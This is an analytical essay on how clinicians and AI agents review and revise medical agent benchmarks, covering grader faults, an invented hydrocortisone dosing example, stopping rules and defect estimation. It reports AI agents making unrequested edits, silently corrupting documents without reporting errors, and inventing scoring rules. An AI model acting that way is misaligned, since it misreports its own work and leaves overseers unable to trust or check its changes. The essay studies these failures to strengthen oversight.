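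*ClinicalBench* (2026) shows the value of asking reviewers explicitly about the reference answer. An emergency physician reviewed answers to 120 questions about hospital records, rating the reference answer and the model's answer separately for correctness. A faulty reference answer caused 63% of the cases in which the automated grader marked a good answer wrong. Many of the faults followed a pattern, such as the reference-producing software taking "history of" a disease to mean that the patient no longer had it. This physician had an advantage over PhysicianBench's reviewers, because a conflict between the model's answer and the reference shows where to look.

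People can also find content errors that automated checks miss. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an automated audit flagged 14 of 34 agent tasks from various fields, and manual review confirmed that 12 of those 14 were defective. The reviewers examined all 34 tasks and also found a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers, which the audit had missed.

### Defects that it misses

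Omissions are harder to find because nothing on the page points to them. The completeness item prompts the reviewer to look, but the reviewer has to know what should be there, and the lack of specialists probably matters most here. Tailoring the checklist to the task may not help. Liu and colleagues prepared each checklist along with the reference solution, and a language model helped draft the materials. They don't say who wrote the checklists. If the same model wrote both and left the extra hydrocortisone for a fever out of the solution, it would probably leave it out of the checklist too.

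People who design questionnaires deal with this problem through content validation. Several experts rate how relevant each item is, usually from 1 to 4, and say what is missing. The share who rate an item 3 or 4 is its content validity index. For the hydrocortisone task, five endocrinologists might rate the six checkpoints and each list what they would add. If four of the five rated the immediate cardiology referral 3 or 4, its index would be 0.8. PhysicianBench seems to have had one clinician do the first review of each task, and with one rater the index can only be 0 or 1.

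A clinician usually cannot see faults in the software. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) found one in MedAgentBench, the earlier Stanford benchmark. When an agent places an order, the software replies that the request was "accepted and executed successfully", but no code changes the record. An agent that looked up the order later would not find it. MedAgentBench's developers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but the agent isn't told about it. The grader relies on the same message, so a pass means only that the agent sent the right request. A physician could read all 300 tasks without discovering the fault, because it isn't in the text of any of them.

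PhysicianBench avoids this problem because its scripts search the record itself. Its code can still contain smaller faults. For example, a script that looks for "hydrocortisone" might miss a prescription written under a brand name. Errors in shared grading code can also affect many tasks at once. In the audit of 34 agent tasks, two such bugs affected 13 tasks.

Other faults appear only when someone submits an answer. *Veritas* (2026) tested graders by giving them work of known quality. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct repair with one piece removed. On Agents' Last Exam, the graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Across the audit, graders were more often too lenient than too strict.

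Clinicians could run the same kind of test without reading code. They could add fludrocortisone to the hydrocortisone solution, or delete the instructions for persistent symptoms, and see whether the altered plan still passes. The published PhysicianBench process includes neither this kind of test nor a trial run by an agent before approval.

Even trial runs can miss gaps in the grading criteria. Clinicians tested the KlinikeBench cases in simulation, yet Fang and colleagues describe a small trained model, Qwen3-4B, that passed a case about a dangerous heart rhythm while producing garbled statements. It passed because it had covered the required questions and tests and recorded an acceptable diagnosis, and no criterion required its statements to be understandable to the patient.

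Clinicians can also grade some of the finished runs themselves and compare their scores with the automated ones. Ashraf and colleagues had a clinician score the reasoning of four models on 36 MedCTA tasks. The clinician's scores were higher for every model, by an average of 13.5 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the automated scores covered all 107 tasks, but it suggests that the automated grader was too strict. The clinicians who approved the tasks had little way of knowing this, because they reviewed the tasks without seeing any model's answers.

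## Revision by an AI agent: from a reviewer's comment to an approved edit

After the first review, the revising agent edits only the passages that the clinician's comments affect. Liu and colleagues call this step "agentic revision".

A project could instead have the model regenerate every file in the task, with the comments as extra instructions. The clinician would then have to reread everything, because a sentence that was right in the first version might be wrong or missing in the second. *APRES* (2026), which describes a system for revising scientific papers, reports that a model asked for a complete new version tended to shorten the paper drastically. Local edits prevented this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents from 2025 to add one missing point to a report. The agents did so in 90–94% of cases, but they also weakened or dropped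 24–39% of the points the report already covered. A language model scored the reports, so part of this loss may be scoring noise, and newer agents may lose less.

The clinician could also edit the files by hand, which is the surest way to get a dose right. But a new dose in the reference solution often requires changes to rubrics and grading scripts too, and most clinicians don't write code.

In agentic revision, a clinician decides what is wrong, and the agent only has to work out how to correct it. In some other systems, a language model both finds and fixes the faults, with no human reviewer. *PaperJury* (2026) tested such a system on scientific papers, and only about half of the major issues the system raised matched those raised by an expert panel. In software, *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the proposed code changes that only AI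 agents had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Developers may have sent different kinds of changes to AI and human reviewers, so the AI reviews may not have caused the gap.

### From a comment to a diff

The agent starts from the completed checklist. The verdict identifies the kind of problem the clinician found, and the comment gives the details. If the clinician marked the hydrocortisone instruction "Ambiguous" and asked for the word "order", the agent would add that word to the sentence about the referral.

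Each diff records the text before and after the change, the file and location, the checklist item that prompted the edit, and the reason for it. The checklist item matters most to the clinician because it lets them compare the edit with the original complaint, which should make edits that match no complaint easy to spot.

When a correction makes another file wrong, the agent proposes companion diffs, which are edits that fix that file, and groups them under the primary change. The clinician sees every edit next to the comment that led to it and gives a reason for each approval or rejection. The cycle repeats until the clinician has approved every edit, although this doesn't by itself prove that the task is correct.

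Liu and colleagues don't say which model revised the tasks, or whether the clinician who wrote the comments also approved the edits. The choice of approver matters because the original reviewer knows what the comments meant, but a new reviewer might notice a problem the first one missed.

### A constructed example: an unsafe dose

This invented example uses the patient from the hydrocortisone task. The drafting model's reference solution raises her dose from 15 mg to 40 mg a day, 30 mg in the morning and 10 mg in the evening. The agent under test must enter the new prescription in the record, which the real task doesn't require, and a script checks the prescription.

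Taking too much hydrocortisone for months can weaken the bones and raise blood pressure and blood sugar. The reviewer therefore flags a safety problem and writes: "40 mg a day is too much. Use 15 mg in the morning and 5 mg in the evening, and never go above 25 mg a day." The revising agent proposes four edits.

| Edit | File | Before | After | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Reference solution | 30 mg in the morning, 10 mg in the evening | 15 mg in the morning, 5 mg in the evening | Approved |
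| Companion | Rubric for the dose adjustment | Pass if the total is about 40 mg a day | Pass if the total is 20–25 mg a day | Approved |
| Companion | Script that checks the prescription | Pass if there is a new hydrocortisone order of 10–30 mg | Pass if there is a new hydrocortisone order of 5–15 mg | Approved |
| Companion | Rubric for the documentation | No limit on the dose | Fail if the plan gives more than 25 mg on any day | Rejected |

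The edit to the documentation rubric follows the reviewer's words exactly, but it is wrong. During a fever, the patient commonly needs double her usual dose of hydrocortisone for two or three days, which would be 40 mg a day. An agent that included this advice in its plan would fail the checkpoint even though the advice is correct. The reviewer rejects the edit and explains that the limit applies only to everyday treatment. In the next cycle, the revision agent proposes a rubric that fails an everyday dose above 25 mg but accepts a temporary increase during illness, and the reviewer approves it.

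The reviewer has also approved a faulty edit. The new script looks for one order between 5 and 15 mg. The plan that the reviewer called unsafe had orders for 30 mg and 10 mg, so it would still pass because the 10 mg order is within that range. The change looks right in the diff because both correct doses, 15 mg and 5 mg, are also within the range. Liu and colleagues describe scripts that can also check how often the patient takes a drug, and a script that matched each dose to its time of day would not have this fault. But a clinician who doesn't read code is unlikely to think to ask for one.

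### Testing the grader instead of reading it

The reviewer could find the faulty script by having it tested. The diff already contains a plan known to be wrong, from before the edit, and one known to be right, from after it. A technician could enter each plan's orders in a test copy of the record and run the script on both. The script should fail the old plan and pass the new one. Here it would pass both, and the clinician could see the error without reading any code.

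In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used the same rule to turn human reviewers' comments on software into automated tests. A language model wrote each test, and the researchers kept it only if it failed on the code before the correction and passed on the code afterwards. With up to three attempts per comment, they obtained a working test for 481 of 595 comments.

The test also works for rubrics that a language model applies, but its result depends on which answers are chosen. A good plan that didn't mention fevers would pass the faulty documentation rubric, and the test would miss the fault. The clinician should supply more than one good answer, including one that uses every option a competent doctor might reasonably choose.

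Test results may also be more useful to a reviewer than explanations. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied weaker language models reviewing code by stronger agents. When the reviewers received structured evidence that nobody had checked, they rejected more of the faulty code but also more of the sound code. With official test results, five of the six reviewers rejected more of the faulty code and less of the sound code, and two judged all 122 examples correctly. Clinicians are in a similar position when they review code that they couldn't have written, and nobody has checked the reason attached to each diff either.

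### Other ways a revision can go wrong

An agent can mistake a question for an instruction. If the reviewer asks "Does she need fludrocortisone?" to find out whether the draft considered it, the agent might add the drug, which could harm this patient. Questions are common in reviews. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 31% of human reviewers' comments on human-written code, and 17% of those on agent-written code, were about understanding the code. As a simple check, the agent can write one sentence on what it takes each comment to mean, and answer any questions before editing anything.

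An edit can also fix the reviewer's example without fixing the underlying problem. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example from programming. A reviewer points out that a function meant to accept only positive quantities accepts −3. The revised function rejects negative numbers, so it passes a test that uses only the reviewer's example, but it still accepts zero. In the hydrocortisone task, the agent might respond to the complaint about 40 mg by writing 35 mg, which is still too high. To catch this, someone other than the revising agent should choose a case that the reviewer didn't mention, such as 30 mg, and check that the grader rejects it.

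Alenezi also simulated the revision of small programs with 441 faults that a reviewer had raised. One rule treated a comment as settled once the line it referred to had changed. When a fault was still present, this rule counted it as fixed in 72.9% of checks. With tests written from the comments alone, the rate was 13%. He deliberately included partial repairs in the simulation, so these figures don't measure how often real edits fail, but they do show that a changed line is weak evidence that a fault has been fixed.

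A third kind of failure leaves one file inconsistent with the others. The contingency plan might still tell the patient to "return to 40 mg" if her symptoms persist. The clinician could easily miss this, because a diff shows only the text that has changed. Software can search all the files for each value that the edit replaced. A person or the agent then has to look at each match, because some will be correct, such as a "10 mg" that refers to the patient's current morning dose. It also helps to run the finished reference solution through all the checkpoints, because failing one means that the solution and the grading conflict.

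Fixing one error can introduce another. Suppose the revising agent repairs the prescription script by making it add up all the hydrocortisone orders. Liu and colleagues' scripts count only orders created by the agent under test, which excludes the patient's old prescriptions. If the revising agent dropped this condition, the script would add the patient's existing 15 mg to the new 20 mg and fail the correct plan for exceeding 25 mg. The remedy is to rerun every known good and bad answer after each cycle, even for problems that seemed settled. In Alenezi's simulation, testing each fault only until its first pass caught none of the faults that came back. Retesting whenever the relevant code changed, using tests written from the comments, caught 88.3% of them.

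Agents also make changes that nobody requested. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to justify every change in working code, usually their own, and remove any change they could not justify. They removed 40.5% of the unrequested changes and 2.6% of the necessary ones. Asking an agent to check its own changes is therefore worthwhile, but most of the unrequested ones remain.

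In PhysicianBench, the clinician can reject an unrequested change only if it appears in a diff. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) found that leading models from early 2026 damaged an average of 25% of a document's content after 20 rounds of editing. The errors were few but severe, and the models didn't report them. The safest arrangement is for ordinary software to compare the complete files before and after each cycle and block any change that isn't in an approved diff. Liu and colleagues don't say whether their system does this or relies on the agent to list its own edits.

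### When the agent has to fill a gap

If the reviewer had written only "dose too high", the revising agent would have had to choose the new dose itself. The best record of what agents do with gaps like this comes from the creativity benchmark *AGC-Bench*, for which Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) used an agent to convert published benchmarks into a common format that a computer can run. Conversion differs from revision, but the agent does similar work, producing instructions and grading code from a source document.

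The researchers reviewed 155 completed attempts. The most common recurring failure was making up a scoring rule where the original paper was vague about how to score an answer. The next most common was leaving out the settings for a language model that acts as a grader. The agent also paraphrased prompts that it should have copied word for word. Less often, it turned a task with images into a text-only one, or reversed the direction of a task. Beaty and colleagues don't give a count for each failure, so we can't tell what share of attempts went wrong.

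Each of the main failures now has its own check. The agent must cite a section of the paper or a source file for every scoring rule, and the system compares the rule with the paper before a trial run. Code copies the prompts wherever possible, and the system flags any prompt it can't trace to its source. Another required step extracts the grader's settings. After these checks, one of four team members still reviewed each converted benchmark, with each member reviewing 60 to 71 candidates.

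Requiring a revising agent to cite a source would suit medical tasks. For example, the agent could propose a new dose only if the dose came from the reviewer's comment, the specialist's answer or a named guideline. Otherwise, it would have to ask the clinician. This would stop the agent from making a clinical decision without telling the clinician, though it could still cite a source that doesn't apply to the patient.

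### How often agents apply comments correctly

Liu and colleagues don't report how many edits their clinicians rejected, so there is no figure for medical tasks. The nearest evidence comes from software. Zhang and colleagues evaluated an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026. They gave it the code and a human reviewer's comment, but not the test they had made from that comment. The agent's revisions passed the tests for 234 of the 481 comments, or 49%.

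The true success rate may well be higher. Of the tests the agent passed, 82% checked the text of the code instead of what the code did, and some tests accepted only one way of making a correction. In one case, a reviewer wanted to remove a 200-character limit, but the test checked for the name of a particular type of text field, so a revision that removed the limit another way would have failed. However, the researchers had already discarded vague or conversational comments, which made the agent's job easier, and clinicians' comments are not filtered this way.

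In tests by Chen and colleagues, research agents carried out more than 90% of requests to add content to a report, as judged by a language model. Editing a reference solution is closer to revising a report, while editing a grading script is closer to revising software. If the same difference holds for medical tasks, most of the misapplied comments will be in the grading scripts, which are the files clinicians are least able to check.

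### When an agent reviews and a human edits

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a benchmark of 120 professional tasks, some in healthcare, with five levels each. It reverses the roles of expert and agent. Experts write the tasks and their grading criteria, and a review agent criticises the drafts using review criteria that human experts wrote and refined.

The agent checks the format, whether the input files are authentic, whether the task gives away its answer, and whether someone could verify each grading criterion. It also attempts the whole task through the same interface as the agents that the benchmark will test. It then returns one of five verdicts, from "Strong Accept" to "Reject", along with a list of problems. For each problem, it identifies the faulty part and the criterion it violates, and suggests a correction. The author makes the changes and resubmits the task. Once the agent's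 verdict is "Accept" or better, two randomly chosen human reviewers examine the task independently, and both must accept it.

This arrangement has two advantages over PhysicianBench's. An expert makes every edit, so a model never chooses a dose. And because the agent attempts the task, it can find a missing file or a broken tool, which a clinician reading the text would miss. However, the author has to carry each correction through all the files, and these tasks average 134 grading criteria each. The agent's criteria also mostly concern how the task is built, so the two human reviewers still have to decide whether the expert's professional judgement is right.

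Authors may also ignore an agent's advice. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied 54,791 comments that five coding agents made on software projects. The best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code, and they were less likely to act on long, complicated comments. A comment counted as resolved when someone closed the discussion, which doesn't guarantee that the fault was fixed. An advising agent should therefore keep its comments short and propose exact wording. But an author who reviews that wording is judging a model's edit, much like a clinician in PhysicianBench, and may feel the same pull to accept it.

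The two arrangements can be combined, with clinicians commenting and approving edits as they do now and a separate agent attempting the revised task after each cycle. In the constructed example, a trial agent that correctly advised a double dose during a fever would have failed the documentation checkpoint. The clinician would then have seen good advice marked as a failure, even if the faulty rubric had looked reasonable in the diff.

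## When the review is finished: convergence and other stopping rules

PhysicianBench finishes a task by approval convergence, which means that revision and approval repeat until the clinician has approved every edit.

Liu and colleagues report that tasks needed at least two review rounds on average, but they don't define a round. If the first checklist review counts as round one and the approval of edits as round two, any task with even one comment needs two rounds. The average could then mean that clinicians approved nearly all of the agent's edits the first time. If only approval rounds count, clinicians sent tasks back to the agent for further edits at least once on average, which would suggest a stricter review.

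### What approval convergence shows

The rule ensures that no edit listed as a diff reaches the benchmark without a clinician's approval. But it shows only that one reviewer agrees with the edits on the screen, so the task can still contain defects.

If the reviewer misses a defect in the first review, there is no comment on it and so no edit to reject. For example, if the reviewer of the hydrocortisone task didn't notice that the solution lacked advice about fevers, the task would converge without that advice. A task converges at once if the reviewer chooses the favourable verdict for every item, even if they read it carelessly.

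The agent can also overlook a comment. The rule counts only edits, so if the agent responds to four of five comments and the clinician approves those edits, no edits are rejected or pending and the review ends with the fifth comment unaddressed. Requiring the clinician to close each comment, as well as approve each edit, would prevent this.

Finally, the reviewer can approve a bad edit. In the constructed example of the unsafe dose, the clinician approved a prescription script that still passed the 40 mg plan, so the task would have converged with the fault in place.

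In later rounds, clinicians are unlikely to find mistakes they missed in the first. The approval screen is built around the edits, and Liu and colleagues describe no step in which the clinician rereads the finished task. A clinician may notice an old mistake near an edit but is not required to look for one.

### A model of the defects that remain

A small model with invented numbers shows how much difference rereading makes. Suppose a draft has ten defects. In each round the reviewer finds 60% of the defects present, and the agent fixes all of those but introduces one new defect for every ten fixes. The reviewer finds six defects in the first round. Four remain, and the six fixes add an average of 0.6, which makes 4.6. Every later round reduces the number by the same proportion:

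defects after a round = defects before it × (1 − 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = defects before it × 0.46.

The average number of defects therefore falls from 10 to 4.6, then 2.1, then 1.0. This assumes that the reviewer rereads the whole task each time and could in principle find every defect. The table shows what happens without each of these assumptions.

| Defects left | Reviewer rereads the whole task | Reviewer rereads the whole task but can't see two of the defects | Reviewer sees only the edits after round 1 |
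|---|---|---|---|
| In the draft | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After round 1 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| After round 2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| After round 3 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| In the long run | 0 | 2 | 4.3 |

A reviewer might be unable to see a defect because it is in the grading code, or because only an endocrinologist would recognise it. More rounds with the same reviewer won't reveal it. If a task has both defects, the loop ends with every edit approved and both defects still in the task.

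If the reviewer sees only edits after the first round, they get no second chance to catch the four defects missed at the start. Later rounds catch only some of the mistakes the agent introduced while fixing the other six. PhysicianBench is probably closest to this column, although a clinician who spots an older defect can presumably mention it.

Under the model, a round without complaints is weak evidence that no defects remain. A reviewer who finds 60% of defects has a 40% chance of missing the only one left, and a 16% chance of missing both if two remain. A second clinician reading the task afresh would help. If that clinician also finds 60% of defects, and the two miss defects independently, the chance that both miss a single remaining defect is 16%.

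Real reviews may do worse than the first column shows. Reviewers tend to find the obvious defects first, so the share of the remaining defects they find probably falls each round. The agent may also introduce defects as it makes fixes. If every second fix introduced a new one, three full readings would leave 3.4 defects instead of 1.0.

### Fixed rounds, retry caps and quorums

A project can instead set the number of rounds in advance. *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations* (Jarchow, Bobrowski and colleagues, 2025) did this for 25 test items about measures meant to extend healthy life, such as fasting. One of the researchers drafted the items and expected answers, and four experts reviewed them in three rounds. In the first round, the experts examined separate subsets. In the second, the full benchmark was revised. The team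 then reworded the items into several formats, and all four experts reviewed the whole benchmark again in the third round.

PhysicianBench would benefit from a last round like this, because the experts saw the finished wording, including all changes since their last reading. With a fixed number of rounds, however, the review ends even if the last round uncovers serious problems, and nobody checks the corrections made in that round. Publishing the number of problems found in each round would let readers judge whether a fourth round was necessary.

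A retry cap limits the attempts at each item. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, used one to build PhysAssistBench, which tests how well a model helps a doctor who is working with a patient and a health record. It has 324 sessions of four turns each, and language models wrote them from real hospital records. Every turn had to pass three gates:

- The planned searches and orders had to fit the type of task.
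- The searches had to return some data.
- A language model had to find the reference answer safe, complete and free of invented facts.

If a turn failed, the system retried it up to three times, then dropped that patient and moved to another. It used about 2.5 patients for each finished session.

The cap saves effort on records that can't support a good session, but it also affects which patients the benchmark includes. Du and colleagues warn that their pipeline may select an unrepresentative group of patients because it keeps records that suit its planned scenarios.

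Retries also make a gate easier to pass. Suppose the model that checks answers misses a certain unsafe answer one time in five. If the writing model gives that answer on all four of its attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Repeated attempts could have a similar effect in approval convergence, which has no stated cap on the number of cycles. A clinician who remembers rejecting an edit is less likely to let it through later than a model that checks each attempt afresh, but the risk still grows with each cycle.

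Human reviewers found faults in PhysAssistBench after its turns had passed all three gates. A physician reviewed a quarter of the sessions and judged 95% of them clinically plausible. The team turned her comments into new instructions for the pipeline and regenerated the sessions she had flagged. Eight annotators with backgrounds in AI research then checked every turn and found that 8% of the rubric items still needed revision.

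Under a quorum rule, an answer is accepted when enough repeated runs agree. In the MedCalc-Bench audit, *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, four of five runs had to agree on a recomputed score, or three if another run came close. The rule removes random slips but keeps any mistake the model makes consistently.

### Consensus and stability in Delphi studies

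A review by several experts can stop when they agree or when their answers stop changing. Researchers have studied both rules in Delphi studies, which health researchers use to collect expert opinion on questions without an established answer. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of statements separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and rate the statements again.

A consensus rule stops the study when a set share of the experts agree, but there is no standard share. *Establishing Internationally Accepted Conceptual and Operational Definitions of Social Prescribing*, a study protocol that uses 80%, reports thresholds from 51% to 100%. Suppose ten endocrinologists vote on whether the hydrocortisone task should require an immediate cardiology referral, and seven say yes. That is enough agreement under a 70% rule but not under an 80% rule. A team that chose its threshold after the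 vote could get whichever result it wanted. *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors* therefore advises researchers to set their stopping conditions before collecting data, and to publish those conditions.

Stability means that the answers have stopped changing between rounds, whether or not the experts agree. In *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007) measured stability and consensus separately in a three-round study with 12 participants. They treated rising agreement, a narrower spread of ratings and fewer written comments as signs of growing consensus. To measure stability, they compared how participants ranked the statements' importance in successive rounds.

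The difference matters for treatment decisions. Suppose the ten endocrinologists split five to five on the referral, and split the same way in the next round. Their answers are stable but there is no consensus, and a third round would probably change nothing. Approval convergence can't reveal a split like this because only one clinician decides, and the task would require whichever choice that clinician preferred.

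*Generating Question Prompt Lists From Electronic Health Record Data* (He, Bhasuran and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which ratings were steady but the raters still disagreed. Language models wrote questions that patients could ask about their laboratory results, and three family physicians rated them over three rounds. The researchers improved the models' instructions after each of the first two rounds. Between the second and third rounds, no physician's average ratings of GPT-4o's questions changed significantly. But one physician considered only 71% of the questions clinically valid in the second round and 74% in the third, while the other two accepted at least 97% both times. The model wrote new questions for each round, so this isn't a strict test of whether the physicians would repeat their own ratings, but it suggests that they disagreed because of lasting differences in judgement,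 which further rounds would not have removed.

Some studies require both consensus and stability. In *Identification of threshold concepts in the undergraduate orthodontics curriculum*, at least 80% of the experts had to agree, and from the second round on their answers also had to be stable. Answers counted as stable if McNemar's test, a statistical test, found no significant change since the previous round. With a small panel, this test can miss large changes. If five of ten experts switch from disagreeing to agreeing and nobody switches the other way, the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.06. That is just above the usual limit of 0.05, so the answers would count as stable even though half the experts had changed their minds.

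Many Delphi studies use neither rule. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, a review of the method, reports that more than 70% of Delphi studies run for a set number of rounds instead of stopping at consensus. It describes three rounds as ideal for most purposes.

Two other practices from Delphi studies would suit medical benchmarks. *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care* carried every question into the next round, even if the experts already agreed on it, so they could change their minds. Benchmark developers could likewise include in each new round the passages clinicians had already approved. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* kept the statements that hadn't reached consensus after three rounds and reported them as areas of divergence. A benchmark that did the same would show its users which checkpoints are contested.

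| Rule | The review stops when | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval convergence | The reviewer has approved every edit | PhysicianBench | Anything the reviewer didn't notice |
| Fixed number of rounds | The planned rounds are over | Three rounds for the 25 longevity items | Problems introduced or found in the last round |
| Retry cap | The item passes or its attempts run out | PhysAssistBench | Faults that the gates miss, and a skewed choice of cases |
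| Quorum | Enough repeated runs agree | Four of five runs in the MedCalc-Bench audit | Mistakes that the model makes every time |
| Consensus | A set share of experts agree | The 80% rule for social prescribing | Mistakes that most of the panel share |
| Stability | Answers stop changing between rounds | The orthodontics study, alongside consensus | Disagreements that nobody has resolved |

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

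Capture-recapture estimates how many defects are left, which none of these rules does. Biologists use it to count animals such as the fish in a lake. They mark and release some fish, then later check what share of a second catch has marks. Software engineers adopted the method in 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection had missed, according to *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. Two reviewers' lists of defects take the place of the two catches.

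Suppose two clinicians review the same draft without consulting each other. One finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The first clinician therefore found six of the second clinician's ten defects, or 60%. If the first clinician found 60% of all the defects, then 12 is 60% of the total:

total defects ≈ 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

Together the clinicians found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different defects, so about four remain unfound.

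This estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. With eight shared defects instead of six, the estimated total would be 15, with one defect unfound. With four, it would be 30, with 12 unfound. The estimate can therefore change a great deal depending on whether two comments are counted as the same defect. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer to report a range. For the two clinicians, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 16 to 25 total defects, so between zero and nine could be unfound.

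The calculation also assumes that the reviewers work independently. The second clinician must be no more likely to find a defect that the first found than one that the first missed. This assumption often fails because some defects are easier to see than others. Both clinicians will probably notice a dose of 400 mg, and two internists may both miss a subtle error in endocrinology. The lists then overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. If the draft contained ten more defects that neither clinician could recognise, the lists would be the same, and the formula would still give 20 when the true number was 30.

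Shared guidance has a similar effect. If both clinicians use the same checklist, and it covers doses but not follow-up, they will tend to find and miss the same defects. Reading each other's comments also increases the overlap. Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one clinician concentrates on the drugs and the other on the laboratory results, few defects appear on both lists and the estimate is too high.

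Experience with software inspections suggests that capture-recapture estimates are usually too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, say the method underestimates the remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. They propose correcting the estimate with a factor based on past experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial.

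Two clinicians are therefore too few for a trustworthy estimate, but comparing their lists can still reveal a poor review. Suppose a second clinician reads a random sample of finished tasks without seeing the first clinician's comments. If most of the defects the second clinician finds are new, the first reviews missed a lot. Finding few new defects is less informative, because both clinicians may overlook the same kinds of error. The project could also plant known errors in some drafts and count how many the reviewers find. This measures the detection rate directly, but only for the kinds of error planted.

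### False convergence

A review can also appear to converge without the task improving, and one cause is fatigue. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* warns that participants who face an indefinite number of rounds may become frustrated and agree just to finish. In PhysicianBench, rejecting an edit brings the task back for another cycle, while approving the last open edit ends the work, so a tired clinician has a reason to accept wording that is merely tolerable.

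Tired reviewers can produce the same usual signs of progress as reviewers who agree. Holey and colleagues counted a fall in written comments as a sign of consensus, but people also comment less when they lose interest. *Using and Reporting the Delphi Method for Selecting Healthcare Quality Indicators*, a systematic review, notes that stopping too soon may give invalid results, while many rounds cause fatigue and dropout. It says that two or three rounds are usually recommended, but that there is very little evidence on the best number.

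Dropout can produce a consensus by itself. Suppose 10 of 16 experts (63%) agree with a statement. If four of the six who disagree leave, agreement rises to 10 of 12 (83%), although nobody has changed their mind. *Expert Consensus on the Nutrition Care Process in Guatemalan Hospitals* had 16 participants in its first round, 11 in its second and 12 in its third, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the stability of the consensus.

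Deference is another cause. A clinician who is unsure about an edit may accept the revising agent's confident explanation. This is most likely for edits outside the clinician's expertise, such as changes to code or to treatment in another specialty. The approval record would look the same as if the clinician had checked the edit and found it correct.

A project can also reach full convergence by dropping the tasks that don't converge. Suppose a team starts with 120 tasks, its reviewers can't settle 20 of them, and it publishes the other 100. The team can truthfully say that every published task reached full approval, but it could say the same after dropping 60. All 100 PhysicianBench tasks converged because the benchmark included only tasks that converged.

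### What a benchmark should publish

A team that publishes a benchmark should state its stopping rule and what it does with tasks that don't meet it. For example, it could decide in advance that any task still in dispute after three rounds goes to a second clinician. The team should also define a round and publish the number each task took, because an average of two could mean that every task took two rounds, or that most took one and a few took eight. The tasks that took eight should be rechecked, since they may be ambiguous or their reviewers may have given in.

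The number of rejected edits also matters, preferably broken down by file type. If clinicians rejected 20% of the edits to reference solutions but none of the edits to grading scripts, they most likely couldn't judge the scripts. A low rejection rate could mean either that the agent was accurate or that the reviewers were lenient. Planting a few bad edits among the real ones would help distinguish the two.

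Benchmark developers should report how many tasks they excluded at each stage and why. Du and colleagues come closer to this than most, reporting that in pilot runs of PhysAssistBench about 12% of turns permanently failed the first gate, 5% the second and 10% the third. Liu and colleagues give no comparable figures for the consultations excluded from PhysicianBench.

Finally, the developers should keep a public record of defects found after release and the benchmark version that corrects each one. *Scalable Stewardship* recommends maintaining benchmarks as living documents, with clear versions and documented assumptions. The record also helps check the original review. If the estimate from two clinicians' lists was that about four defects remained in a task, and users later reported ten, the clinicians had probably missed the same defects. A short record is harder to interpret, because it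 may only mean that few people examined the benchmark.

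## Whether another panel would produce the same tasks

Even if a review finishes properly under any of these rules, the tasks can still depend on who reviewed them. A different internist might have removed the requirement for an immediate cardiology referral from the hydrocortisone task, and some agents that failed the task would then have passed.

### Three meanings of reproducibility

Scores are the easiest part of a benchmark to reproduce. Another team can download the finished tasks, run the same agent and compare the scores, although this doesn't test whether the tasks are right. PhysicianBench supports such reruns well because Liu and colleagues supply each task as a self-contained software image with the patient's record already loaded. Scores still vary because agents perform differently from run to run. GPT-5.5 completed an average of 46% of the tasks per run, but only 28% in all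 three runs.

Repeating the review is harder. New clinicians review the same drafts, and the team compares their flags and changes with the first panel's. This requires the unreviewed drafts and a log of the first panel's decisions. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) release both for *JHealthBench-L*, the Japanese localization of HealthBench. They publish the text of every criterion at each stage, where it came from, and the physicians' reasons for changing it.

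The most demanding test is to repeat the whole process, with a model drafting tasks from the source cases and a new panel reviewing the drafts. Hisada and colleagues make this possible in principle by naming the drafting model (the April 2026 version of GPT-5.5) and publishing its prompts. But the model searched the web while drafting, so the same prompt could now lead to different sources, and OpenAI could withdraw that version. Outsiders can't rebuild PhysicianBench, because the consultations come from Stanford's own records and Liu and colleagues don't name the drafting model.

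*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI agents that talk to simulated patients, has the construction process that is easiest to repeat. Its software uses a published prompt to write new patient scenarios on demand, which is possible because no clinician has to approve each one. Repeating the process therefore tests the generator, but it doesn't show whether a second panel would make the same judgements.

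### How JHealthBench-L was built and reviewed

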